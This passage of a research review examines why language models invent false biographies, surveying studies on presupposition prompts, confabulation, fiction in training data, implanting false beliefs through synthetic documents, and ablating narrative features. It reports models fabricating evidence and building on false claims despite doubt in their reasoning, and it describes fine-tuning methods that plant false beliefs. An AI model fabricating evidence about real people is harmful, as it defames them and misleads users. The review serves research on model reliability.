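### False premises and requests for scandals

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) uses about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each worded at five levels of insistence. For Brellvik, the first level would be "Did Oda Brellvik commit fraud?" The second would suggest that she did, the third would ask for the evidence of her fraud, the fourth would ask for an article about it, and the fifth would demand an article with citations.

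The models agreed more often as the wording became more insistent, whether the claim was true or false. Even models that write out their reasoning before they answer failed to reject 26% to 42% of the false claims across all levels of insistence, and 37% to 70% at the fifth level. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two reasoning models supported a false claim. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, almost all of it at the two levels that asked for a piece of writing. A genre prior might explain this, since an article needs evidence. But the requests at those levels also assume most firmly that the claim is true. The study didn't include a request for an article about *whether* the claim is true, so it can't separate the effect of asking for an article from the effect of assuming the claim.

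*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a paper by the developers of an open model, describes the closest test involving private people. Some prompts assumed a lawsuit that never happened, and others tried to get the model to write false biographies of private individuals. The model almost always rejected the claim of a lawsuit, except in the one tested language with little training data. It refused most of the biography requests, and its other answers included disclaimers or didn't reasonably point to a real person. Results varied widely between names and languages, and the paper gives no counts.

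This is a better result than the leading questions about Robby Starbuck produced, but a developer's test of one model is weak evidence about others. No one seems to have compared "Who is she?" with "List her scandals" for the same people. Asking for a list sets a particularly strong premise because it implies several scandals, and a model that has invented one still has to fill the rest of the list.

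### Errors that lead to more errors

In the mixture of genres, one sentence about a tragic event makes a crime report much more likely, so a single false sentence could lead to a whole false plot. Results from ul Islam and colleagues at first seem to support this. In their five-part answers, accuracy dropped from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row and rose from 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row.

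But such streaks can appear even if no answer influences the next. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed ones. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on easy topics and 10% on hard ones, for an average of 40%. After four correct answers in a row, the topic is almost certainly easy, so the chance of getting the next one right is 70%. After three errors in a row, the topic is probably hard, and the chance is 12%.

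Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by changing a fact in the first sentence of each biography themselves and letting GPT-4o write the rest. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's birthday from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The errors lowered the accuracy of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but that of the second sentence only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Accuracy across all the text after the first sentence was slightly higher with the introduced errors (91.2%) than without them (90.8%).

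Factual errors evidently don't spread much by themselves. However, a wrong birthday fits an obituary, a fan page and a crime report equally well, so it wouldn't make a model more likely to change genre, but "Ford gained attention due to a tragic event" would. GPT-4o has also learned many facts about Ford and can return to them after a false start, which it could not do with Brellvik. A better test of the mixture would begin some biographies with a wrong birthday and others with a false arrest, for both famous and unknown people. If the model added a trial and a grieving family after the arrest but no further errors after the birthday, that would show that the plot spreads rather than the error itself.

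The responses that Sathyanathan and colleagues read hint at this. In 57% of them, the model's written reasoning expressed doubt about the claim. In 82% of those, the model then introduced a small error while gathering support and built on it until it reached a confident false conclusion. But the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often a model makes such an error and recovers.

Semantic leakage is a related effect in which an irrelevant detail in the prompt steers the answer. Suppose someone writes, "I'm reading a crime novel on the train. Who is Oda Brellvik?" and the model describes a murderer. The novel has nothing to do with her, but mentioning it makes the model more likely to describe a crime. Kim and colleagues note that associations within a prompt can make a wrong answer seem to fit, even when the model has facts that contradict it. Their experiments don't measure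 the effect of irrelevant details separately.

Leakage is so far only a plausible explanation for false biographies. It might have contributed to the answer about Holmen, if earlier stories about his brother were still in the chat. An experimenter could test it easily by replacing the crime novel with a cookbook and asking about the same names. If leakage is the cause, the model should invent more crimes for any unknown name with the novel than with the cookbook. A conviction taken from a namesake would appear only for that name, whichever book the user is reading.

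### Emotional wording and role-play

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked four fairly small models about the world of Harry Potter and about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. They put each question directly, as an emotional appeal ("It would mean the world to me"), with a logical lead-in, and with a claim to authority. They tested the models in their original form and after two kinds of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a subject.

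The statistical model adjusts for several other factors, including how closely connected the names in a question are. Emotional wording multiplied the odds of a hallucination by e^2.69, or about 15. If a direct question had a 5% chance of producing one, the emotional version would have a 44% chance. Logical wording divided the odds by about 8, and authority divided them by about 3.

This large effect probably doesn't reflect an increase in false scandals about senators. Shah and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incoherent or fabricates something unrelated to the subject. They put plausible but false statements about a senator in a separate "non-factual" category. Two thirds of the answers also came from models that had undergone unlearning, and the analysis doesn't estimate the effect of emotional wording separately for ordinary models. It therefore doesn't show whether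 a frightened tenant who begs a chatbot for information about a new landlord would get a more dramatic answer than a calm one.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested role-play on facts that a model had shown it could recall. They took trivia questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again after various introductions. In one, a weak student called Bob is trying to pass a hard test alongside the cleverer Alice. Some were written in a persona, such as a nervous person who stammers through the request, and others told the model to be accurate.

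Between 4% and 14% of the known answers came out wrong, depending on the model, the introduction and the set of questions. The personas and the Bob scenario raised the error rate by at most 3.4 percentage points compared with introductions written to resemble normal use, so role-play wasn't the main reason for the errors. Part of that increase may have other causes, since the Bob scenario also contains deliberate typing errors and encourages guessing. After an instruction to be truthful, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

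Overriding therefore happens under quite ordinary conditions. But the test for known answers used trivia answers of at most five tokens, which are too short to contain a plot. It is still unknown whether role-play makes a model replace a person's real life with a better story.

### Semantic illusion and confabulation

In an October 2026 study, Kim and colleagues show how often a model answers wrongly even though it can produce the correct fact. Semantic illusions, which some rewording of the request corrects, correspond to overriding. Gap-filling covers confabulations, which no rewording corrects, and most cases in which the model expresses uncertainty.

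The rewording test used trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. One version asked only for answers, while the other also told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The wrong answers divided as follows.

| Version | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With an invitation to admit uncertainty | 64% | 4% | 32% |

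By this measure, nearly two thirds of the errors are overriding. That share is surprisingly high, and it depends on a generous definition, under which a model has a fact if it answers correctly even once. For a typical question in this group, Llama answered correctly on only about four of 30 rewordings (13%) and Gemma on about five (17%).

Simhi and colleagues use a much stricter standard for what counts as known. They tested a Llama model of the same version and size, partly on the same collection of questions. Out of every 1,000 questions, it reliably answered about 660 correctly and never answered about 306 correctly. With their realistic introductions, it got 5.2% of the known ones wrong, or about 34. If the 306 stayed wrong, there would be 340 errors in total, and overriding would account for only 10% of them. Overriding's share of errors can thus be a tenth or nearly two thirds, depending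 largely on whether the model has to recall a fact reliably for it to count as known.

Neither figure applies to private people. Trivia questions have well-documented answers, but Brellvik's employer or birthday may never have appeared in a model's training data, so almost every error about her would be gap-filling. The rewordings were also all questions, so they show that wording can keep a model from recalling a fact it has learned, but not that asking for a story does.

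Inviting models to admit uncertainty reduced confabulation from 36% to 4%. But a single "I don't know" under any wording was enough to count a question as one where the model admitted uncertainty, so the result means that models can admit nearly all of their gaps under some wording, not that they usually do. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because tests have rewarded guessing.

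The distinction also affects which repairs work. Seven methods that use a model's uncertainty to find errors corrected, on average, about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected in the answers-only version, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. A better-worded question may bring out the right fact about Marie Curie, but a model with no information about Brellvik needs a source or has to say it doesn't know.

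### A test that could decide

A decisive experiment would change the frame while keeping the person, the length and the demand for truth the same. It could use 60 well-known people, 60 obscure volunteers who provide records of their lives, and 500 invented names. The model would receive four requests about each:

- a plain "Who is this person?"
- an encyclopedia entry
- the true story of the person's life
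- a list of the person's scandals, if there are any

Every request would ask for about 150 words of true information. Running each request in three fresh chats, both with and without web search, would produce 14,880 answers.

The number of invented names the experiment needs depends on how rarely the answers contain invented crimes. If 5% of plain answers and 10% of life stories contained one, an experimenter would need about 435 independent answers per frame for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Requiring a fixed length also pushes a model to make things up when it has no information about a name. The instructions should therefore allow the model to fill the space by explaining what it could not establish, and the experimenter should count such answers separately.

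To detect overriding, the experimenter would first ask the model short, separate questions about each well-known person's career, family, criminal record and death. A fact would count as known only if the model answered correctly six times out of six, as in Simhi and colleagues' test. A life story that contradicted a known fact would be a clear case of overriding.

Each group needs a different method for checking claims. Zhao and colleagues' automatic checker agreed with human judges on 89% of claims in biographies, but it relies on Wikipedia and Google, so it suits only the well-known people. The volunteers would have to check the claims about themselves. Every biographical claim about an invented name is false. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, applied this rule to questions about the career of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist. But Wilgarten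 had appeared in print by 1989, so a model might have learned about him. The invented names should be new, and the experimenter should search for each one before using it.

Life stories are the hardest to score. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026), which examines AI-written stories about science, finds that existing methods have trouble telling acceptable storytelling from factual error. "Brellvik unlocked the clinic on a cold morning" might be harmless scene-setting or a false claim. Raters could mark such details separately and judge the remaining claims as confirmed, contradicted or unconfirmed. Finer categories risk more disagreement between raters. One of Renze's raters agreed with the original audit in 95% of cases on whether a scene was confirmed, but in only 63% on which of four categories it belonged to. Other raters would mark crimes, victims, twists and lessons. They would see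 single sentences in random order so that they could not easily guess the frame.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A genre prior fills gaps | For obscure and invented people, life stories contain more crimes, victims and lessons than encyclopedia entries of the same length |
| A genre prior overrides facts | Life stories of well-known people replace known facts with more dramatic ones, and encyclopedia entries do so much less |
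| Rewarded guessing | Invented people get complete but mostly ordinary biographies in every frame |
| False premise | Invented people have crimes in the lists of scandals and hardly anywhere else |
| Confused names or learned associations | A few real people are accused in every frame, with the same details each time, while invented names are not |
| Misread source | Accusations appear only with search switched on, and their details come from the pages it found |

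More than one of these results could occur at once. The experiment also could not show whether a genre prior came from novels or newspapers.

Asking the plain question about invented names would be useful even without the rest of the experiment, since public complaints can't be used to measure how often models accuse strangers. If the model attributed a crime to none of the 500 names, the true rate for similar names would very probably be below 1%. A current assistant might refuse to describe most of the names, as Apertus 1.5 did with private people, which would leave too few inventions to compare across frames. In that case, the experimenter could use older open models that still answer.

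## What models learn from fiction in their training data

To find out whether a model learned a plot from novels or from newspapers, researchers can examine the training text, or train models on chosen texts and compare them. A common suspicion is that fiction contaminates factual answers, but people use the word contamination for three different things:

- A model learns a fictional claim as fact. If someone posts a short story about a swindler called Oda Brellvik, a model trained on it might later describe the real dental technician as a swindler.
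- A model learns a fictional pattern. It has never encountered Brellvik's name, but it applies a genre prior from thrillers to her.
- A system uses fiction as a source. It searches the web, finds a satirical article or a page about a television drama, and repeats the contents as fact.

Researchers have most thoroughly tested whether models learn false claims, though mainly with false news reports and encyclopedia entries rather than novels. There is less evidence on whether models learn story patterns, and most of it comes from a comparison of two small models and an unexpected result in an experiment on invented events.

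Models use fiction as a source through the prompt, so training experiments are only indirect evidence about it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, placed false statements in the prompts of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the unmodified model went along with a statement, it almost always mentioned where the statement came from, which would help a reader check it. They add that models act on false facts more often when the facts are in a narrative style, but give no figures. A version of the model that they had trained to accept such statements named the prompt as its source more often when they rewrote the statements as news articles or policy documents.

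### What the training text contains

Johnson and colleagues examined Dolma, an open collection of more than three trillion tokens for training language models. They used two small classifiers, trained on a larger model's ratings, to score 13.3 million three-sentence passages for agency, setting and events. People rated 400 passages as a check. The researchers planned a sample that follows Dolma's proportions but leaves out code, mathematics and scientific papers.

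| Source | Planned share of passages |
|---|---|
| General web pages | 63% |
| News sites | 21% |
| Wikipedia and a related collection | 6% |
| Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books | 5% |
| Reddit | 5% |

In the final sample, news sites supplied about 2.8 million passages and Project Gutenberg about 260,000. A model trained on such a mixture would have many chances to learn crime plots from journalism. But the table doesn't show how much of the text is fiction, because Project Gutenberg also has histories and essays, and the general web pages include short stories.

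How Johnson and colleagues chose the passages makes the sample even less suitable for such an estimate. They drew 75% of it only from passages that another classifier had rated as more likely narrative than not, and the remaining 25% without this filter. If 10% of Dolma's passages would pass the filter, such passages would make up 75% + 25% × 10%, or 77.5%, of the sample. If three times as many would pass, the figure would rise only to 82.5%. Johnson and colleagues warn against applying the sample's absolute figures to Dolma as a whole.

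Narrative text also isn't necessarily fiction. One of the high-scoring examples that Johnson and colleagues give is a report from Norwich Magistrates' Court, in which a doorman describes one woman punching another.

Narrative features vary by source. Reddit and Project Gutenberg score high on conflict and on focalization, which is how much a text presents events from someone's point of view. They score low on temporal grounding, which is how firmly a text places events in time. Wikipedia has the opposite profile. Pages about crime and law score high on conflict but low on focalization.

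Like the pages about crime and law, the false biography of Arve Hjalmar Holmen does not describe anyone's thoughts or feelings. This is weak evidence that the pattern came from news, because almost any six-sentence biography would leave them out.

It is also hard to tell from a source's name what a particular passage is like. Scores vary slightly more within Reddit than across the whole sample, and the same is true of pages that an automatic classifier labelled as creative writing. Personal blogs and user reviews score high on focalization too, although many of them are presumably true. Johnson and colleagues did not test what a model learns from this text by training one on different mixtures of it, so their study shows only what a model could learn.

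### A model with novels and a model without

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. One version learned from two billion words of Wikipedia. The other learned from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from the website Smashwords. Roland and So then hid words, one at a time, in Wikipedia articles and novels that neither version had seen, and counted the correct guesses.

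| Test text | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Unseen novels | 54% | 66% |

Even on Wikipedia, the version trained on novels did better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "would" and "know". Roland and So suggest that a model learns from novels to keep track of people through a text, since a pronoun usually refers to someone the text has already introduced. The same version did worse on some personal names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which it fell furthest behind.

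The result for names looks relevant to false biographies, but it has two possible explanations. One is that a model trained on novels might learn a weaker link between names and facts, because a full name in an encyclopedia usually belongs to a real person, while a novelist can give a name to anyone and invent the rest. The other is that this version saw a quarter less Wikipedia text, which could explain the result without any harm from fiction. To guess that a hidden word is "Ronnie", a model often has to know something about a particular Ronnie, and it may have missed the article that mentions him. Guessing pronouns depends much less on such facts. Training a third version on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of news would help to separate the two explanations.

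Roland and So also used both versions to generate new sentences. The version trained only on Wikipedia produced dry statements about elections, birds' nests and pop charts. One was about elections to the Lok Sabha in British India in 1902, but the Lok Sabha, the lower house of independent India's parliament, did not exist until 1952. A model can evidently invent facts, in the style of an encyclopedia, without being trained on novels. This version may still have learned some fictional plots from Wikipedia's many plot summaries.

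About half of the sentences from the other version contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. Novels made up only a quarter of its training words, but they probably supplied more than a quarter of its training sentences, because dialogue tends to come in short sentences. Neither version was answering a question, so the result shows that a model trained on novels can write like a novelist, but not that it would do so when someone asks who Oda Brellvik is.

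The passages that became easiest to predict after training on novels all had several characters, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot, such as a tender scene at a hospital bed. Novels may therefore teach a model about dramatic encounters that an encyclopedia covers poorly. However, novels are full of such scenes, so a random selection of passages might look similar. The model tested, BERT, is also old and very small, and filling a gap in a sentence is very different from writing a biography.

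### Documents about invented events

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn facts from documents about events that never happened. The researchers used GPT-4o to invent about 100 events, including the people and places involved, and to describe each one in news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The events were meant to be realistic, with no magic or space travel. They then trained base versions of Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

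Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events, then tested them with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had failed to answer without the relevant document. Training on the documents raised the models' accuracy, especially that of the larger models, while training on web text alone did not. Structured lists of the invented facts raised accuracy least, although the models memorised the lists almost perfectly. Models may therefore learn a false claim more easily when it appears in a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry than when a single page states it plainly.

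In one version of the experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out every document about a third of the events. Accuracy on questions about those events still rose, only slightly less than on the others. Either the models learned these facts directly because the invented events overlapped, which the researchers consider possible, or the models learned what kinds of things GPT-4o tends to invent. *Shared Imagination* found something similar when models guessed the answers to one another's questions about nonexistent concepts.

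This experiment is the most direct evidence so far that training on invented text teaches a pattern that carries over to new cases. But the pattern could be as trivial as the usual wording of the correct option. The questions were also about invented events, so the experiment doesn't show that the pattern would affect answers about real people. The invented documents didn't seem to displace real knowledge. The models became slightly worse at predicting the answers to real trivia questions, but they also did after training on web text alone.

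A model may also learn another model's stock characters from its training data. Sutradhar and Roger trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents that Claude models had written about many false facts. They then gave it a false fact that was not in the training data, about ice in East Antarctica growing thicker. In the answer they published, Llama named the leader of the research team as Dr. Helena Vasquez-Marsh, which is close to Elena Vasquez, the name Claude Sonnet 4 most often gives an invented expert. Llama may have picked this up from Claude's documents, but one answer isn't enough to establish that, because Llama may use similar names without this training.

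### Implanted beliefs

A model may repeat a false claim in a quiz without relying on it anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how deeply models accept false claims they learn from documents. For each of 24 false claims of varying plausibility, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents about the claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One of the plausible claims was that a real golfer, Dustin Johnson, rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, when in fact he joined it.

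Slocum and colleagues tested models with more than direct questions about the false claims. They trained one model on documents claiming that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven. They also told models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The models still treated most of the false claims as true, including the plausible ones. In a separate experiment, giving Qwen3-32B more time to reason made almost no difference. In one answer, it wrote that 350°F was the usual advice but still chose 450°F.

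Claims that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. This is a form of overriding, unlike the case of Dustin Johnson. If a model gives the false version about him under every wording, the false claim has replaced the fact.

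These results apply only partly to fiction, because the training documents imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers that stated the claim as true, which makes them more like hoaxes than novels. Very few private people appear in 40,000 documents, and the beliefs were weaker when Slocum and colleagues used 8,000. But a model that knows nothing about Brellvik has no correct fact to compete with a false one. The closest comparison is with claims about events after the model's training data ended. Those results are hard to interpret because the unmodified model often preferred the false version too. The real events, such as the fall of Assad's government in Syria, tended to be more surprising than the false alternatives.

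A model can also repeat a false claim when asked but make little use of it in another task. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false web documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a game that required using the same facts to choose a card, training on the false documents increased wrong choices that matched the false claims by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Slocum and colleagues found a much stronger effect on behaviour, but the tasks and training differed too much for a close comparison.

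Tian and Rizoiu also used Facebook posts containing a misleading claim about arrests for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the posts stated that people had been arrested for arson, even when they did not reproduce the inflated number of arrests. In another test, where the number stayed at 24 and only the wording changed, the misleading wording was enough to make the models claim that there had been arrests. The models evidently learned the accusation more easily than the number. But a phrase that recurs in many posts is easier to learn than a number whatever the phrase says, so this result does not show that models favour stories with villains.

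### Telling Hogwarts from Eton

If models regularly mistook fiction for fact, they should have trouble recognising famous fictional things. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with a measure from *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026). They asked Qwen3-8B whether a thing was real or fictional, started its answer with "It is", and recorded the probabilities of the next word. For each thing e, they calculated

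p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

and averaged the result over three wordings of the question and three sets of instructions. Reality separation is the average p(e) of 24 real things minus the average p(e) of 24 fictional ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that cannot tell them apart scores 0.

Sutradhar and Roger paired each fictional thing with a real one of the same kind, such as Hogwarts with Eton College and Gotham with Baltimore. A second set paired newly invented names with real ones, such as the city of Brennmark with Trondheim. They tested the original model and 25 modified versions, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false fact.

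| Fictional things | Model | Average p(e), real | Average p(e), fictional | Reality separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | Trained on false documents | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly invented | Trained on false documents | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The original model distinguished famous fiction from reality almost perfectly, which is good evidence against the idea that models treat everything in their training text as fact. Versions further trained on false documents still gave real things a high probability of being real, but they gave invented things unrelated to those documents an average probability of 34%.

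Nutter and colleagues call this side effect reality drift and found a more extreme case. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents that describe AI systems with unusual habits and mention invented companies and products. The average probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. When they trained the same model on false facts instead, its separation between real and made-up things fell much less. Documents full of invented names may cause more reality drift than documents with a single false claim, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

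However, in both cases the researchers added the documents after post-training, whereas models normally learn from novels before it. In another experiment, they trained a base model on documents about one such habit and then gave it a short post-training of their own. The average probability it assigned to made-up things being real was only five percentage points higher than in a comparison model. The 55% figure for Harry Potter therefore shows a risk of adding documents late in training, but provides little evidence about the effect of novels in pre-training.

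A high reality separation does not protect Oda Brellvik either. The model has probably learned from reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan discussions that Hogwarts is fictional, but no such discussion exists for an obscure short story. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related distinction, using separate sets of statements for fictional things that a model may have encountered, such as cities in films and games, and for invented things that it has not. Although a private person is real, she resembles the second group.

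The list of invented names includes only four people, and their real counterparts are well-known figures such as the philosopher Gottlob Frege. A model could get all four pairs right by calling every unfamiliar name fictional, and it would then call Oda Brellvik fictional too. An experimenter would have to include obscure real people to rule this out. The question also offers "fictional" as an answer, whereas "Who is Oda Brellvik?" implies that she exists.

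Most importantly, the measure covers whether things are real, not whether claims about them are true. In *War and Peace*, Napoleon stops beside the wounded Prince Andrei after the Battle of Austerlitz. Napoleon and the battle are real, but the prince and the meeting are invented. A model might classify all four correctly and still report the meeting as part of Napoleon's life. It could likewise classify Holmen as real and still falsely call him a murderer.

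### Labels on training documents

One possible remedy is to label fiction and unreliable documents during training. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened models' belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A notice that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" didn't help with plausible claims either. The models could easily recognise the documents as false when asked, but evidently made little use of this ability during training.

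In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false learned the claim as if it were true. This occurred in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. They also found the problem with claims labelled as fictional. They argue that training favours treating a claim as true. A model can learn the claim together with its negation, but further training tends to undo this.

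According to Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the models learned the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in the 100 metres in 2024, and predicted that he would easily beat an amateur sprinter. When the documents named the actual winner, Noah Lyles, and similarly corrected five other claims, the models still expressed the false beliefs 39.9% of the time on average. A specific correction works better than a warning, but correcting a claim about a private person would first require someone to know the truth and write it down.

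Only one of the methods Slocum and colleagues tested completely prevented a model from learning false claims. They trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and included an instruction saying that the claims were false and that the model had to pretend they were true. After training, the model did not repeat the claims when the instruction was absent. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing what it states in its own voice. The same instruction was less effective in ordinary documents, the form novels normally take in training data.

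Labels may be better at limiting side effects. Nutter and colleagues put a short tag in front of each document that marked it as a separate kind of text without calling it false. The average probability that the trained model gave to famous fictional things being real fell from 52% to 26%, and for made-up things it fell from 59% to 28%. But the tag also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach. If this carries over to novels, a genre label might make a model less likely to use a thriller's plot in an answer about somebody else, even if the model still learns the thriller's claims.

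These experiments added labels to a narrow set of documents late in training. The results don't rule out a benefit from labelling throughout pre-training, which would give a model more opportunity to learn what the labels mean. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that when documents conflict, models favour the more frequent claim or the source that seems more trustworthy. A label might therefore help if a satirical article about a politician contradicts a hundred news reports, but if a short story is the only text that mentions Oda Brellvik, the model has no better source to favour.

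## What happens inside the model

Training experiments can show which patterns a model can learn, but not whether it uses them when someone asks about Oda Brellvik. Researchers can investigate this by recording the numbers a model computes while processing a text, changing some of them, and comparing the outputs. If story patterns cause false biographies, weakening those patterns inside the model should make false biographies rarer. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this, but did not use biographies.

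### Heads, neurons and features

The models in these studies process text in a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Each token has its own long list of numbers, and every layer adds to the numbers in that list. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. When the model continues "Marie Curie was born in", a head can copy information about her from "Curie" to "in". Neurons work on one token at a time. Each responds to certain patterns in the list of numbers that represents the token, and adds a pattern of its own. Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

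A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that researchers train to break the list into more meaningful parts, called features. One feature might be active on place names and another at the ends of sentences. The autoencoder approximates the list x as

x ≈ b + Σ_j z_j d_j

Here b is a constant, d_j is the direction of feature j (a fixed pattern of numbers), and z_j is its activation (how strongly the feature is present). Most activations are zero for any given token. Researchers can switch a feature off by subtracting z_j d_j from the list (a form of ablation), or steer the model by adding a multiple of d_j. The features are useful but not unique, since another autoencoder might split the same numbers into different features.

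### Switching off the story features

Liu and colleagues had three language models rate 13,530 short passages from 18 genres for agency, event sequencing and world building. The researchers then ran the passages through GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the average activity of every head, neuron and feature. They selected those whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the narrativity ratings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the passages by a component's activity gives exactly the same order as the ratings.

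| Model | Heads selected | Neurons selected | Features selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 (1.4%) | 3,470 (1.4%) | 2,529 (0.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 (2.7%) | 4,157 (0.9%) | 1,211 (0.1%) |

Automatically generated descriptions suggest what the features respond to. One Llama feature responds to "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences", which sounds like part of a story. But a Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86 responds to "punctuation and sentence endings", perhaps because stories have shorter sentences than court opinions. The features also partly reflect differences between genres. When Liu and colleagues compared passages only with others of the same genre, the typical correlation fell to about 0.3. None of the 18 genres is news reporting, so the study may have missed components that matter for crime reports.

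To check the selection, the researchers used 394 other passages that people had rated. Switching off the selected features made the models worse at predicting text, and performance dropped more on more story-like passages. The correlation between the drop in performance and narrativity was 0.86 in Gemma and 0.84 in Llama, but close to zero when the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen features instead. The selected attention heads had much weaker effects.

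Liu and colleagues then had Gemma and Llama respond to 900 requests, half for stories and half for explanations of the same topics. They left out GPT-2 because its texts were often incoherent. Two other language models rated the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the average ratings changed after ablation.

| Rating | Gemma, story features | Gemma, random features | Llama, story features | Llama, random features |
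|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | −1.86 | −0.36 | −1.53 | −0.06 |
| Event sequencing | −1.40 | −0.44 | −1.20 | −0.11 |
| World building | −1.27 | −0.36 | −1.03 | −0.05 |

Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which features had been turned off. In 78 pairs, at least two of them judged the story written with random features turned off to be more story-like. Turning features off made some texts very short or repetitive, but the difference remained when Liu and colleagues excluded these.

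When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the unmodified Llama wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls. With the features most closely related to agency switched off, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began to give instructions. Switching off the agency features also reduced event sequencing more than switching off the event features did. Characters therefore seem to be central to how these models represent stories. A question about a named person supplies a character, which might activate some of these features before the model writes anything.

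The features also help the models understand stories. On a test of identifying the sensible ending to a four-sentence story in English, ablating them lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points and Llama's by 6.4, relative to random ablation. Accuracy on elementary science questions did not fall significantly more than under random ablation. Permanently removing the features would therefore make a model worse at ordinary reading, even if it reduced false accusations.

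### The effect on false answers

If stories fill gaps in a model's knowledge, as Sui and colleagues propose, ablation should make the model less likely to choose false answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with three sets of ready-made answers. The table shows the change in correct choices, in percentage points relative to random ablation, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | What the model compares | Gemma | Llama |
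|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | A true answer and common misconceptions | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | A person's unsupported reply and a corrected version | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN | Model replies with and without support in a source | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

The intervals narrowly exclude zero for TruthfulQA in both models. For FaithDial, they exclude zero only in Gemma, where the change goes against the hypothesis. Neither model shows a clear change on BEGIN. The intervals also aren't adjusted for the 54 comparisons made across heads, neurons and the other tests, so two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if ablation had no effect.

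The TruthfulQA gain amounts to about 23 of 817 questions for Gemma and 20 for Llama. Before ablation, the models scored only 25.0% and 28.9%, where random guessing would score 22.6%. If ablation had merely scrambled their choices, the scores should have fallen towards 22.6%. They rose, so ablation seems to have had a more specific effect. But TruthfulQA tests misconceptions that people often repeat, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model can learn these from its training text and doesn't have to invent them. Ablation might have weakened a preference for familiar claims without affecting how often the models invent new ones.

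FaithDial and BEGIN are closer to the original hypothesis because Sui and colleagues used them too. However, none of the three tests shows what a model would write by itself. For each ready-made answer, Liu and colleagues calculated

score = log P(answer | context) / length of the answer in bytes

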